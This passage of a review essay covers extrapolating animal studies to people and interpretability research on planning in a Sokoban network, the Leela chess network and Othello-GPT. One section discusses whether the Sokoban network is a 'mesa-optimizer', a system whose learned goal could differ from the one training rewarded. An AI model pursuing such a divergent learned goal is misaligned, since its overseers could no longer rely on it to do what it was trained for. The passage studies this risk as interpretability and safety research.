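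Results also depend on how researchers cause the illness. Some produce a stroke by blocking an artery with a thread, and others use a blood clot. O'Collins and colleagues note that t-PA tends to do better in the animals with clots, as one would expect of a drug that dissolves them. Its mediocre average therefore combines fair tests with unfair ones, which is a risk of choosing a surrogate by its symptoms rather than their cause.

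Other failures come from differences between species, including the viruses they carry. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in animals and in patients, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect because rodents don't carry the virus that causes it. Animal studies can also produce false alarms. Asimov Press' *Everything Wrong with Mouse Studies (Kinda)* describes an experiment in which modified immune cells killed most of the mice within 14 days, and the researchers warned that patients would suffer the same harm. Surgeons had already given much the same treatment to 106 patients and seen no sign of that harm.

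### Do mice and people respond alike to injury?

Inflammation looked like a clear case of species difference. By 2013, researchers had run nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and all had failed. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) tested whether genes respond alike in mice and people.

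They used white blood cells from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 patients with burns, and four healthy volunteers given a low dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison. They compared these with cells from mice that had been through similar injuries. They selected the genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in people, 4,918 of which had a counterpart they could measure in mice. They then measured how well the changes in mice matched those in people, using R², which is 0 when two sets of numbers are unrelated and 1 when they lie on a straight line.

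Gene changes in patients with injuries closely matched those in patients with burns, with an R² of 0.91 and 97 percent of the genes changing in the same direction. Between people and mice, R² was at most 0.09, and only 47 to 63 percent of the genes changed in the same direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

*Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Takao and Miyakawa, 2015) analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. It included only genes that had changed significantly in both species. Of these, 77 to 93 percent changed in the same direction, and the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.68.

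An invented example shows how the choice of genes can produce both results. Suppose 100 genes respond to burns in people. In mice, 20 of them also respond, 18 in the same direction as in people. The other 80 barely change in mice, so about 40 of them will appear to match by chance. Seok's method counts all 100 genes and gives 58 matches, which is close to chance. Takao and Miyakawa's method counts only the 20 that respond in both species and gives 18 matches, or 90 percent. The two papers also used different scales, which exaggerates the contrast because an R² of 0.09 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.3.

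Takao and Miyakawa blamed the earlier result on "inappropriately biased methodologies" (quoted in the blog post *Pick one*, 2014). They chose genes that change a lot in both species. That choice doesn't force the genes to change in the same direction, so their own result is not an artefact. But it leaves out every gene that responds in people and not in mice, and a drug aimed at one of those genes is likely to look useless in mice even if it helps patients.

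A researcher who has only mice can't compile either list of genes, because both depend on knowing what happens in people. This is Steel's extrapolator's circle again. Such a researcher would want to know how often a gene that responds in mice responds the same way in people. When Seok and colleagues started from the genes that responded in mice, R² rose, but only to 0.22 at most, which is a poor basis for prediction.

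A third team, Weidner and colleagues, also objected to how both papers had selected genes. In *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, they blamed the contradiction on subjective filtering and a lack of standard methods. They compared whole sets of related genes, which avoids having to choose a cutoff for a "significant" change in a single gene. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, they found that responses in some of the mouse models were comparable with those in people, while others were not.

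The data had limits that no reanalysis could fix. Another blog post, also called *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2013), pointed out that Seok's team had studied blood cells, not the mechanisms directly related to the injury. The patients were also in a worse state than the mice. The median patient had burns over 53 percent of the body, compared with 25 percent for the mice, and the patients had received surgery and many drugs. Gene activity returned to normal within four days in mice but took one to six months or more in patients.

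Even so, part of the difference is surely biological. Most strains of mice die only at doses of 5 to 25 milligrams of endotoxin per kilogram of body weight, whereas 30 billionths of a gram per kilogram has reportedly put a person into shock. The doses differ by a factor of at least 100,000, although death and shock are different outcomes.

Some readers took the result much too far. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a 2013 commentary, said there was "no reason to believe" that mice would match people better in any other field. That claim extrapolates from inflammation to all of medicine, so it needs the same kind of support that critics demand of mouse studies.

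### What defenders of animal research say

Few people defend animal research as it stands. Sueur sorted 86 works that cite Ineichen's study and found that ten defend animal experiments, all with conditions, and twelve criticise them. Sueur favours methods without animals and did the sorting alone, so the counts are a rough guide. Several of the defenders work on critical illness, where many organs fail together and cells in a dish are a poor substitute for animals.

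Others defend narrower uses of mice. Warren, one of the leaders of the Seok study, told Harvard Magazine in *Mice Aren’t Men* that mice have been valuable for studying specific genes and biochemical pathways. In Harvard Medical School's *comparing mouse human immune systems*, Shay describes a project that lets researchers look up whether a particular gene behaves alike in the mouse and human immune systems. For someone studying one gene, this is far more useful than a general judgment about mice. Most types of immune cell have similar patterns of gene activity in both species, with some exceptions.

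Ineichen and colleagues also ask what the 5 percent success rate should be compared with, since it counts against animal research only if another method would do better. Medical devices, for example, largely reach approval without animal tests. If their success rate is just as low, animal testing may not be the main problem.

The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about rigour. Sueur argues that if bad experiments were the main problem, results from better ones should hold up in people more often, yet more rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller effects. But rigorous studies would find smaller effects if weak experiments had produced inflated ones. In the ALS mice, the effects shrank almost to nothing under more rigorous testing, which matched the results in patients for three drugs. To settle the question, researchers would need to check whether the effects that survive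 rigorous testing hold up in people more often than the rest.

One proposed reform is to make animal experiments less uniform. Laboratories usually keep genetically similar mice in identical conditions, which makes small effects easier to detect, but those effects may depend on the strain or diet used. *Living inside the box* (Sundberg and Schofield, 2018) reviews how such conditions affect mouse models of disease. Ineichen and colleagues report that drugs that work across varied laboratory settings tend to be more promising in people. However, studies in several laboratories usually find smaller effects, so they need more animals to detect them.

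Regulators have started to accept other methods, such as miniature tissues grown from human cells. In the United States, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs, and to rely more on human cells and computer models. One critic in Sueur's sample infers from the change in the law that animal tests were never scientifically necessary, which doesn't follow. A dish of human cells avoids the difference between species, but it has no circulation or liver and doesn't grow old as a person does, so researchers have to justify extrapolating from it too.

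### Questions to ask of a result in animals

Anyone who wants to apply an animal result to people can ask the following questions, most of which have a counterpart for neural networks:

1. Is the effect real in the animals? The groups should be large enough, and the researchers should have assigned animals at random and judged the outcome without knowing which had received the treatment.
2. How many similar experiments found nothing, and would anyone have published them?
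3. Does the effect appear in other strains, at other ages and in other laboratories?
4. Does the animal's illness have the same cause as the patient's, and does treatment start at the same stage?
5. At which step between the treatment and its effect are the species most likely to differ, and has anyone compared them there?
6. If a study reports that animals and people agree, how did the researchers choose what to compare, and could they have made that choice before seeing the human results?
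7. How often have earlier inferences of this kind succeeded, out of how many attempts?

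## How does a small network plan its moves in Sokoban?

It's worth checking how well the findings hold in Sokoban before extending them to language models. Three teams have studied the same network design in this game. One measured its behaviour, and the other two, which shared a member, examined its internal workings.

Sokoban requires planning because many pushes can't be undone. The player can only push a box from behind, so a box in a corner can never leave it, and a box against a wall can only slide along that wall. Even a box on a target can make the level unsolvable if it blocks the way for the others. The player therefore has to plan the order in which to move the boxes as well as their routes.

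On boards of unlimited size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The levels in this research are small, with four boxes and an 8×8 playing area inside a border of walls. Even so, a conventional search program took up to 15 minutes to find the shortest solution for a single level.

### The network and its behaviour

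Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced this network's design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and called it DRC(3,3). DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, and the numbers mean that the network has three layers and runs three times, or for three ticks, before each move.

Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board. These numbers are arranged in 32 channels, each of which is like a transparent sheet laid over the board with one number on each square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using a small grid of weights called a kernel, which is the same everywhere on the board. Information therefore mostly spreads one square at a time, although the network also passes board-wide averages and maximums from one tick to the next. After the third tick, a final stage converts the last layer's numbers into a probability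 for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

Guez and colleagues trained the network by reward alone, without a model of the game, and used its behaviour to judge whether it planned. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better when it has more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of new levels at the easiest difficulty. A large ResNet, which has no recurrence, solved 96 percent, and two networks whose designs imitate planning algorithms solved only 56 and 57 percent. After just 20 million steps, DRC(3,3) already solved 80 percent of levels, compared with 14 percent for the ResNet.

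A large collection of good rules of thumb might also produce this behaviour, so researchers had to look at the network's activations to find out whether it has a plan.

### A plan that researchers can read and edit

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and probed it for the direction from which the player will next step onto each square and the direction in which a box will next leave it, with "never" as a possible answer for both. A probe given only the network's 32 numbers for a single square did far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square where that part will happen.

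Together, the answers formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop tick by tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The network seemed to be searching from both ends, but the evidence was a set of examples rather than a measurement.

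The evidence that the plan affects behaviour was stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. They edited the network's state, adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the network pushed the box the long way in 80.6 percent of cases, compared with 4.1 percent when they added random patterns of similar size. Similar edits to the player's own route worked in 98.8 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for random patterns. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, all simple.

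In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on thousands of positions from difficult levels. They scored the probes' predictions with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases and gives few false alarms. They then edited the state and counted how often the next action changed to match the edit.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended | Edits that worked for at least one alternative |
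|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will receive the next box | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe could usually predict which box would move next, but editing the information it read almost never changed what the network did.

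Many of the edits to box direction failed because the network often ignored an edit that would have pushed a box somewhere it could not get out of. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The last column shows these results. This is a fairer test of the probe, but it gives each edit three chances to succeed.

The scores for the player's direction are lower than the 98.8 percent that Bush and colleagues reported, probably mostly because the levels were different. Bush and colleagues tested those edits on levels where the player had a long walk before reaching any box. On ordinary levels the player is often pushing a box, and then the plan for the box determines where the player goes.

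### Extra time to think

If the network builds its plan gradually, it should play better when it has more time before its first move. Researchers can give it this time through "thinking steps", in which they show it the same board again and ignore the move it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, and the gains were larger on levels with long solutions. During these steps, the plan that the probe read became longer and more accurate.

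The extra time mainly prevented early mistakes. In levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it didn't have them. In one level, for example, the network without thinking steps moved one box slightly to the right and then, while pushing a second, cut off a third from its target. With thinking steps, it placed the second box first and left room for the others. However, performance fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

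The network also has a way of getting extra time without any help. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "pacing" and argue that training encouraged it because it gives the plan time to develop. They have several pieces of evidence:

- Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push does the most damage.
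- At the start of a circle the plan is worse than at comparable moments elsewhere, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68. It then grows by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37.
- Six forced thinking steps removed about 75 percent of the early circles.
- When the researchers retrained the network with an option to wait at a lower cost than moving, waiting replaced many of the steps it had spent in circles.

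This account of what pacing is for is convincing, but it doesn't mean that the network represents its own need for more time. A probe trained to detect whether the network was moving in a circle reached an F1 score of only 31, compared with 13 for answering "yes" every time. The network may pace just because a half-formed plan makes harmless moves more likely than pushes.

### How the network builds a route

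Probes can detect a plan in a network but don't show how the network formed it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and could read the plan from many of them without a probe. They call these path channels. For example, in a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will move right. Other path channels represent the player's moves or a mixture of directions.

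Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. This lets the network store two planned moves for the same square. If one box has to move right across a square now and another has to move down across it later, the network holds the second move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel after the first box has passed.

By examining the kernels that connect these channels, the researchers worked out how a route develops:

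1. **Starting.** Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the player put the first positive numbers into the path channels next to them.
2. **Extending.** If "box right" is active on a square, one kernel activates it on the next square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box. Another activates it on the square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels add turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's, so a route tends to go straight until it can't.
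3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets contribute negative numbers, which keep the route from spilling over them.
4. **Pruning.** The kernels that spread positive numbers also spread negative ones. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative numbers travel back along it and erase its last few squares, which lets another route develop.
5. **Selecting.** Where short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, they suppress one another until only the strongest remains. The researchers call this winner-takes-all.

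The extension kernels contain a small piece of knowledge about the game, namely that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. Nobody programmed this rule into the network. A complete model of the game would also predict, for example, where the player ends up and which boxes are in the way. Taufeeque and colleagues claim only to have found parts of such a model.

### One box, two equally good routes

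Suppose a box is above and to the left of its target, with open floor between them. The box can go down then right, or right then down, and both routes are the same length. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the network's first few steps on a level like this.

Both routes appear during the first step, when the "down" and "right" channels have similar values on the box's square. Over the following ticks, the extension kernels lengthen both routes from both ends, and the turning kernels add the corners. Meanwhile, "down" and "right" suppress each other on the box's square. The "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does, so "down" dominates by the end of the second step. The extension kernels then strengthen the rest of that route.

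A simplified calculation shows why such a small advantage is enough. Let D and R be the strengths of the two directions, s the weight with which each reinforces itself, and c the weight with which each suppresses the other:

new D = sD − cR

new R = sR − cD

Each update then multiplies the difference between them by s + c and their total by s − c. As a share of the total, the difference therefore grows by a factor of (s + c)/(s − c) per update. By the end of training, the average weights were about 0.5 for s and 0.2 for c, which makes this factor 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A difference of 2 percent would become decisive within about five updates. The real network has other inputs and limits on its activations, so this calculation illustrates the principle but doesn't predict the timing.

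To check that this competition determines the route, the researchers removed the kernels connecting "down" and "right" and ran the network on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes then stayed active.

The researchers tested pruning in a similar way, on a larger level with a dead end. The route growing backward from the target reached a junction, continued straight because the straight kernels are stronger, and hit a wall. Negative numbers then spread back to the junction, the route switched to the other branch, and its two ends met. When the researchers forced the numbers near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit stopped a route from fading in 85 percent of cases for long-term channels but only 49 percent for short-term ones. The explanation is therefore less complete for short-term plans, where negative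 numbers also serve other functions.

### How strong is the evidence for this account?

The most direct test was to erase the network's memory of its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board. The network solved 57.6 percent fewer levels when they did this to the 59 path channels and 10.5 percent fewer when they did it to the other 37 channels. Part of that difference comes from the larger number of path channels, so they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, and the network still solved 41.3 percent fewer levels.

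They then edited the channels to make the network take a different action. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the earlier box probe, a small improvement given the margins of error. The improvement was much larger for the player's channels, from 20.7 to 53.2 percent. Edits to the few channels that hold only the next move worked about 99 percent of the time. Because these channels come just before the output, this result confirms how the plan leads to a move but adds little evidence about the plan itself.

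The account also predicted a way to fix one of the network's failures. The network often fails on boards much larger than the 10×10 levels used in training because the numbers in its path channels fade after 10 to 15 squares. If routes grow by spreading activity through kernels, stronger kernels should produce longer routes. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by a constant, and the network solved a 40×40 level it had previously failed. They used a probe to read its moves because its final stage accepts only one board size. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its detailed account reports that 1.2 worked and that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. The same method raised the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15×15 to 25×25.

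Four more networks with different random starts developed similar path channels and extension kernels. According to the main text, all four also had the winner-takes-all pattern, but according to the appendix, "most" of the networks did. As with the language models that Tigges and colleagues studied, the general method was more stable than the details. An automatic search identified between 28 and 38 path channels per network.

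Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first to save steps, but the researchers don't know what triggers the switch. A slight change to the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels at all.

### Does the network search?

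In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They had seen it revise plans but had not found several plans present at once, or any mechanism for choosing between them. They also looked for the value of each plan. A probe covering the whole board could predict the network's own estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares on the planned route. Probes on individual squares did worse and showed no sign of separate values for separate plans. The number of thinking steps that a level needed also didn't match the amount of work it required from a standard search program.

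The 2025 paper overturns part of that conclusion. Two routes can exist at once, and the winner-takes-all connections select one. It is still unclear whether the network also evaluates the routes, which the 2024 paper's definition of search requires.

One experiment suggests that the network chooses whichever route reaches the target first and most strongly, which is simpler than comparing the routes' lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues took a level with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, and started the network with both routes complete except for their last two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

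In ordinary play this usually produces the shorter route, because routes grow at about the same speed and a shorter one is finished sooner. Water poured into a maze also tends to reach the exit first by the shortest path, although nothing measures the paths' lengths. Unlike water, the network works from both ends and erases dead ends. But it appears to check whether a route is possible without comparing how good the possible routes are, which is only part of a search under the 2024 paper's definition.

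### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The answer affects a bolder claim in the 2025 paper, where Taufeeque and colleagues say their network settles whether "mesa-optimizers" that act in an environment exist. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for an AI system that has learned to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry about such systems because the learned goal could differ from the one that training rewarded. As evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues point to their network's planning process and to the numbers in its path channels, which they regard as similar to a value function, a rule that scores each action by how good its consequences will be.

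The claim is reasonable under their broad description of the term. The network builds routes towards targets, discards blocked routes and acts on the result. It learned to do all of this in training, without anyone designing it.

A stricter reading requires a system to compare alternatives by scoring them against a goal that it represents internally. The evidence that the network does this is much weaker. The training reward included a penalty for every step, but the path channels don't record how long a plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret this as a harmless example of a learned value that differs from the reward. It could equally mean that the network has no learned value for whole plans, only a process that tends to produce short ones. The experiment with the 13-square route fits both interpretations.

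A more decisive experiment would alter only the goal. Researchers could edit the channels that mark targets so that an empty square counted as a target, then check whether the same kernels built a complete route to it. If they did, it would be easier to argue that the network has a goal separate from its method of reaching it.

Even if the claim is right, this case gives no evidence about how often learned goals conflict with intended ones, because the network puts boxes on targets, which is what its trainers rewarded.

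### What held in other networks?

The weight-level account covers only DRC(3,3), and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other architectures may learn a different algorithm. In their 2024 paper, they used probes to test two other networks. DRC(1,1) has one recurrent layer and runs it once per move. The ResNet is larger but has no memory from one move to the next.

| | DRC(3,3) | DRC(1,1) | ResNet |
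|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.29 million | 0.99 million | 3.07 million |
| Probe for box direction (F1) | 86.4 on hard levels | 72.3 on medium levels | 84.5 on medium levels |
| Does the plan improve with thinking steps? | Yes | Yes, but it predicts distant moves less well | No, it starts again at every move |
| Does the network pace? | Yes; thinking steps remove about 75% of early circles | Yes; they remove about 60% | It can't |

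The ResNet is the most informative of these networks for extrapolation because it comes close to showing what happens when recurrence is removed. Probes of its activations still predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with about 80 percent accuracy. It built the plan across its early and middle layers instead of over time. So a network can represent a long plan without recurrence, but it needs recurrence to keep improving that plan from one move to the next. The paper also describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but its ResNet results come from probes, which are weaker evidence than the edits to DRC(3,3).

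Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) later compared the performance of Sokoban networks with roughly equal computing budgets, and its results fit the idea that layers and repetition can partly replace each other. Recurrent networks did best with two to four layers, while networks without recurrence benefited from more. The best recurrent network had four layers and earned more reward than the best non-recurrent one, which had eight. These results measure scores, not how the networks plan, so they don't establish that the deeper networks build routes in the same way.

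All of these networks process the board as a grid, so transformers trained on chess and Othello are a better test of what happens with a different architecture.

### Could AI agents rediscover the plan?

If the plan is as easy to find as these studies suggest, other researchers should be able to find it without being told where to look. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried this with teams of six language model agents. They gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them to find out whether such networks form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. The agents worked without internet access in Station, a simulated research community where they run experiments, write papers and read one another's work.

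Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts and counted how many appeared, with supporting evidence, in the agents' final reports. The agents recovered an average of 75.8 percent over three runs. They recovered almost all the findings about probing, 64 percent of those about how plans develop, and 61 percent of those about interventions. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

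This is weaker than a fully independent replication because Chung is also an author of the original study, and some of the language models may have been trained on text that included its findings. But recalling a finding was not enough to score, because the reports had to include experimental evidence. Three versions of another automated system, and a system built on OpenAI's Codex, recovered only 6 to 19 percent with at least as much time for experiments.

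Du and Chung suggest that these other systems did badly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on, which spoiled their later work on plans and interventions. So most of the automated systems went wrong in choosing what to probe for even in Sokoban, where that choice should be much easier than in a language model.

The agents' failure to find planning from both ends is only weak evidence against that finding. Bush and colleagues had only examples of such planning, but the 2025 study identified the kernels responsible. The test did not cover those kernels, so nobody yet knows whether AI agents could work out the full mechanism themselves.

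## What have transformers trained on chess and Othello shown?

Transformers trained on board games resemble language models more closely than the Sokoban network does, because they have the same basic architecture. Some also have the same training objective, except that they predict the next move of a game instead of the next word. Their training data is still very different, since a list of moves contains no explanations, instructions or written plans.

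### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program in which a neural network suggests moves and a search program tries them out. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program, so any look-ahead it found had to happen inside the network. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the small version of GPT-2. It processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. A similar network playing this way on the website Lichess reached a rating above 2600, far higher than most amateurs reach.

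Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so attention carries information between squares instead of between words. The information can travel in either direction, unlike in a language model. Leela was also trained to match moves that an earlier version had chosen with the help of the search program. The Sokoban network learned only from reward, so it is better evidence that planning can develop without a planner to imitate.

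Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple rules of thumb couldn't solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network gave any of the player's correct moves more than 10 percent probability, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50 percent. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

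In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a pawn, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. The changed square mattered most in the early layers. The third move's destination became important in the middle layers, and the first move's destination became important in the late layers. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 percent.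 Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a drop to about 37 percent.

One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. A head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing only this pair's weight had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 percent. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

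The researchers also found heads whose attention followed the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Blocking these heads from passing on information about the third move's destination had an effect at least as large in 60 percent of the puzzles tested. A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

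These experiments are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary play, because puzzles are unusual positions and the researchers kept only about one in forty. In 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original set was 47 percent. In the chosen puzzles where the squares differed, most of the effects were weaker, and the single attention weight mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. The best-understood part of the mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

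### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Disturbing the fifth move's destination square affected Leela's choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes read the seventh move poorly, though better than from an untrained network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

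Cruz also grouped the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The head that Jenner's team had identified mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece the player had just moved and the player's next move landed on a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. The head seemed to respond to the same pattern whether the pattern came at the start of a line or two moves later. This suggests that the mechanism is reusable but works only for certain kinds of tactics.

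Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play at a time and did not claim that Leela compares several. Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves. Disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. Both lines therefore seem to influence the decision, as a search would require. The experiment doesn't show whether Leela estimates the value of each line and picks the better one, and Cruz accepts that the behaviour might be sophisticated pattern matching.

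Neither account fully explains the role of the opponent's replies. Probes could decode them, but patching activations at the squares where they landed had little effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter.

### Finding a move and then rejecting it

Even when Leela's look-ahead finds the right move, its last layers sometimes switch to another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) extracted a move from every layer by sending its result straight to the output stage, skipping the later layers, and then played the layers against one another in a tournament. The chess rating rose to about 1,000 over the first six layers, gained less than 100 points over the next five, and climbed to 2,268 over the last four.

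The researchers used nearly the same selection rules as Jenner's team and found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer of Leela solved but the full network did not. The full network solved 23,601. Almost half of the "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate. Leela usually replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one.

The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles, and the patching results followed the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The training objective didn't cause the failures either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1 percent of the weight, so training on these positions would have pushed Leela towards the solution.

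They suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safe moves that was too strong for these positions. When they shifted its activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. But in a separate set of puzzles, the same shift also let it solve 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making Leela more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because many require a sacrifice.

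Whatever the cause, someone who read the winning line from Leela's activations and assumed Leela would play it would have been wrong in thousands of positions. A plan can causally affect the output without determining it, because other factors affect the output too.

### How Othello-GPT tracks the board

Unlike Leela, which receives the board as input, a network given only a list of moves has to infer the board from them. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so its current colour depends on the moves played since it was placed.

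In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. In new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained a second copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 percent.

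They trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, while slightly more complex, nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes were wrong about 26 percent of the time. The researchers then edited the network's activations until the probe gave one square a different state, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

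The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player to move. Accuracy rose from about 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent. These categories make legal moves easier to predict because the same rule applies on every turn. Nanda and colleagues could also change the board representation by adding a fixed pattern to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

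A later check supports their choice. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that used where discs had been placed but ignored every change of colour. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, so its accuracy was no evidence that the network tracked those changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

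Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that a language model trained on written records of chess games keeps track of the board and estimates the players' skill. The skill estimate helps the model predict moves made by people, but would not help it predict random moves.

A representation of the current board contains no future moves, though, so it is not a plan. Planning would also have done little to help Othello-GPT predict moves, because its training games were played without strategy.

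### A world model or many local rules?

Researchers often call Othello-GPT's board representation a world model, meaning an internal representation of the process that produces the data. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found exceptions to this order. From about the middle of a game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it first represented the whole board correctly. They suggested that simpler rules might be enough to find legal moves when few empty squares are left.

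*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) examined how the network works out the board. One neuron roughly followed the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should be marked as "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 is "mine", and later layers then correct the mistake. It also works in only one part of the board, whereas a programmer would write one general rule for flipping discs and apply it everywhere.

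The researchers found similar specialisation in how the network chooses legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For 75.2 percent of these patterns, at least one neuron across three of the later layers almost perfectly detected a group of patterns that included that one. Switching off such neurons usually changed the relevant move's probability only slightly, as expected if many rules contribute to each prediction. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network probably uses a large collection of independent rules, but couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

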